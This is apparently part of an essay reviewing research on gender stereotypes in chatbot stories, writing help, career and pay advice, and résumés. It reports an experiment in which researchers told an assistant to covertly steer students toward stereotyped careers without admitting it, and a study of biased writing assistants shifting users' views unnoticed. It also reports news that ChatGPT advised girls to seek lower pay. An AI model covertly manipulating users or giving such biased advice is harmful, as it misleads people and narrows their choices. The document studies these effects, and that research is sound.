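The results for feelings were clearer. In one study, 100 people rated, on a scale from 0 to 9, how personally harmful they found different errors. In another, 300 people used the same scale to rate feelings such as upset, irritation, shame and distress. The table shows how much worse people rated errors that followed a stereotype, such as a skirt on a woman, than two other kinds of error.

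| Compared with | People in the study | Women's ratings | Men's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral errors (a toothbrush on a woman) | 100 | +1.06 | +0.18 (could be chance) |
| Neutral errors | 300 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Errors against the stereotype (a skirt on a man) | 100 | +0.73 | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| Errors against the stereotype | 300 | +0.25 | −0.34 |

In both studies, women minded stereotypical errors more than either alternative. In the larger study, men minded errors against the stereotype more than stereotypical ones, but this difference came from things people wear, such as lipstick. For other objects, such as trucks and wine glasses, men rated the two kinds of error about equally, while women still rated stereotypical errors as worse by 0.49 points.

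Wang and colleagues suggest that some men saw lipstick on a man as a threat to masculinity, or reacted with hostility to transgender people, and they would give such reactions less weight when deciding which errors to reduce. That seems right, but it means that reported distress alone can't show which outputs are harmful, because someone first has to judge which distress should count.

The participants also gave reasons why a stereotype is harmful. The most common, at 40%, was that it implies that people should not do certain things. One participant wrote that linking women with dining tables means a man who cooks dinner is "looked down upon". Another 26% of the reasons were about what people feel they must do. Both kinds of reason could apply to jobs. For example, a child who reads only about male plumbers may conclude that plumbing is not for girls.

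### What carries over to stories

The ratings of distress probably apply to only some uses of generated text. Wang and colleagues told people about the errors directly, which they compare to reading about a biased system in the news or noticing the pattern yourself. Someone who reads one story about a plumber named Dave sees no error or pattern. But a woman who asks for ten stories about engineers and gets ten men might well be annoyed, as might someone who reads an article about the test results.

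The effect on beliefs could be weaker or stronger in text than in pictures. A page of search results shows many people at once, so the viewer gets an impression of the gender balance within seconds. A story usually has one main character, so a reader would need many stories to get a similar impression. But a story holds a reader's attention for longer and describes what the person does and feels, which a small picture can't do.

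Science in School's *Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes?* describes an experiment with French speakers in which texts that used both the masculine and the feminine form reduced readers' bias towards picturing men. New gender-neutral forms also reduced it, but by less. This is some evidence for the first part of the third premise, that a text's wording alone can change whom people picture. It doesn't show that the change lasts after they stop reading, and the effect may be smaller in English, where most job titles have no masculine form.

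### Writing with a biased assistant

People also use chatbots to help write about other people, and any stereotype in the suggestions may end up in what they write. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested this with 123 students, most close to graduation. Each student read a short biography of a fictional undergraduate and wrote a career plan for that person. The biographies came in pairs, identical except for the name and pronouns.

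Forty students wrote without AI. Another 41 used a neutral version of Llama 3.3, instructed to suggest careers based only on the person's experience and skills. The other 42 used a version instructed to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones without admitting it. Students in both AI groups had to send the assistant at least three messages, but they wrote the final text themselves.

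A classifier then labelled every sentence as agentic (showing initiative) or communal (showing warmth). The researchers counted the recommended job as stereotypical if more than 60% of US workers in it were the same gender as the person in the biography.

| | No AI | Neutral assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic sentences in plans for men | 75% | 68% | 72% |
| Agentic sentences in plans for women | 63% | 64% | 48% |
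| Difference | 12 points | 3 points | 24 points |
| Plans that recommended a stereotypical job | 45% | 39% | 71% |

The biased assistant mainly affected the plans for women. Students who used it recommended a mostly female job for 70% of the women, compared with 15% for students who used the neutral one. The difference was smaller for men, with 74% recommended a mostly male job, compared with 62%. When the researchers asked afterwards, no student in either AI group said they had noticed anything unusual.

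The evidence is stronger for jobs than for agentic sentences. The rise from 45% to 71% is statistically significant, and because the biographies were identical, the difference between women and men can't come from their records. For agentic sentences, the difference between plans for men and women was 12 points larger with the biased assistant than with no AI, but the published figures are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 2 points to an increase of about 27.

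The experiment shows that a strong bias can pass from an assistant into people's writing. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, because the researchers had told the assistant to stereotype people. When it wrote the career plans alone, its agentic sentences differed by 34 points between men and women, compared with 2 points for the neutral version. No group used a model without special instructions, so the study didn't measure how much bias students would pick up from one.

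The study also measured only what the students wrote, not what they believed. A student may accept the suggestion of nursing just to finish the assignment and think no differently about women afterwards. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues that did measure attitudes. It found that biased writing assistants shifted people's views on societal issues, mostly without their noticing. But those assistants pushed writers towards one side of an issue, whereas a story about Dave doesn't argue for anything.

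An earlier study by Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) found no gender bias in German peer reviews that students wrote with AI help. The assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias to transfer to the students' writing.

### Career advice and pay

If a chatbot gives a girl career advice, a stereotype in that advice can affect her by changing which jobs she considers, even if it doesn't change her view of women in general.

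In October 2026, the children's rights organisation Plan International published a study of how ChatGPT 5.3 answers young people. According to Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report, the model suggested careers such as nursing and childcare to users who said they were girls, and medicine and firefighting to those who said they were boys. It also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay than it encouraged girls to ask for. *Detectan sexismo en ChatGPT con consejos laborales y salariales distintos* (Bustos, 2026) also reports that the advice on jobs and pay differed by gender.

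Advising a girl to ask for lower pay is clearer evidence of harm than suggesting she become a nurse. If she asks for less than a boy with the same skills and both employers agree to the requests, she will probably earn less. Nursing is a reasonable career to suggest, and many girls would enjoy it more than firefighting, but the advice could harm a girl who might have liked medicine if she never hears medicine mentioned.

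The size of the problem is unclear because neither news report gives the number of prompts or how often the answers differed. The model may have suggested nursing to nearly every girl or only slightly more often than to boys. The researchers used a private browser window so earlier conversations wouldn't affect the answers. This makes the comparison between girls and boys more reliable, but many users have a long history with the chatbot, which could make the advice they get more or less stereotypical. The researchers also surveyed about 100 young people on four continents, who were mostly positive about AI.

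A story test wouldn't necessarily reveal such a problem, because it measures which gender a model gives a character with a certain job, not which job it would choose for someone of a certain gender. Assistants in the test by Chen and colleagues wrote about many women in jobs that mostly men do, but a model that does this could still suggest nursing to a girl who asks what she should become.

Children already have gender stereotypes when they first use a chatbot. Science in School describes a 2017 study in which girls became less likely from the age of six to think of their own gender as "really, really smart", and then began to avoid games meant for very smart children. *Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), which is about ChatGPT and careers in science and technology, cites a study of third-grade girls who rated themselves worse than boys at mathematics although their test scores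 were the same. These findings make it plausible that beliefs about gender can affect children's choices. They also make it hard to tell how much a chatbot adds, since a girl may have ruled out engineering years before she used one.

### Résumés and reference letters

Chatbots also write documents that employers read. *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women* (Reese, 2025) describes an October 2025 *Nature* study by Guilbeault and colleagues. When ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical women and men, it made the women younger and less experienced. The researchers found similar stereotypes about age and gender in online images and videos, and concluded that language models amplify them.

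A test that only counts women would miss this difference, which could cost someone a job because employers often select for experience.

But the people in these résumés were hypothetical, and ChatGPT had to invent their careers. A real applicant normally supplies her own work history, so the study would imply direct harm to her only if the model also played down the experience she described. A 2023 study of reference letters by Wan and colleagues, summarised by Hossain and colleagues, is closer to that situation. The models received biographies that differed only in gender, and they still described the men as more agentic and the women as more communal.

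ABC Color's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos* (November 2026), a news agency report, covers another study in which language models wrote résumés that followed gender stereotypes. The models were also biased when they scored candidates and recommended salaries. If an employer relied on those scores or salaries, the harm would be allocational. That harm wouldn't require any reader to change their mind about women, so these findings aren't evidence that a model's stories affect readers.

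### Small effects and many readers

The experiments with a single exposure found small effects on beliefs or none, which is a reasonable ground for scepticism about harm. Wang and colleagues reply that the effects may be too diffuse and slow to show up in a short experiment, and that long-term observational studies would be better suited to finding them.

Experiments can miss effects that are large enough to matter. If years of stories lowered the share of girls who consider a skilled trade from 10% to 9%, the change would matter across a whole country, but a researcher would need about 13,500 girls in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The largest experiment described here had 600 people in total, and they looked at one page of pictures.

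However, the fact that an experiment could have missed an effect is not evidence that the effect exists. Researchers also cannot estimate the total effect by multiplying a tiny effect of one story by the number of stories a child reads, because the effect could fade before the next story or level off after the first few. A child's mother, teachers and friends may also matter so much more that the stories make no difference.

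The size of the harm also depends on what the chatbot's stories replace. If 21% of the plumbers in those stories are women, compared with 5% in the books a child would otherwise have read, she sees more female plumbers by reading the stories. A publisher deciding whether to use the chatbot needs to compare its stories with books, while a developer deciding whether to retrain it needs to compare them with balanced stories.

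### Stories that go against the stereotype

If stories about male plumbers can make girls less interested in plumbing, stories about female plumbers should be able to make them more interested. By the same reasoning, the many female lawyers and doctors in current models' stories may be doing some good, even where the share of women is higher in the stories than in the workforce.

The evidence is mixed. In the French experiment, explicitly mentioning women reduced the bias towards men more than neutral wording did. But in the photo search experiment, people who saw ovens wrongly linked with men gave much the same answers about women as people who saw ovens linked with women. Three pictures were apparently too few to shift beliefs.

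In a study by Baumler and Daumé (2026), which Hossain and colleagues also describe, people wrote stories while a model suggested the next word. Suggestions that followed stereotypes made the stories more stereotypical, but suggestions that went against stereotypes did not remove the tendency to stereotype, because the writers kept supplying stereotypes themselves. A single word is easy to ignore, though, and a whole story about a female plumber might have more influence.

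Hossain and colleagues suggest that a well-configured neutral assistant may even reduce the stereotypes that people bring to the task. Students recommended stereotypical jobs in 39% of plans with its help, compared with 45% without AI, and the difference in agentic language fell from 12 points to 3. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Students who used the neutral assistant recommended male-dominated jobs for 60% of the women and 62% of the men, so they treated the two alike partly by steering both towards men's jobs.

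A school could test the idea more directly by giving half its classes a year of reading exercises in which most plumbers and engineers are women, and the other half exercises in which most are men. It would ask the pupils before and afterwards which jobs they can imagine doing. Writing the stories used to take the most work in such an experiment, but a chatbot can now produce them in an afternoon.
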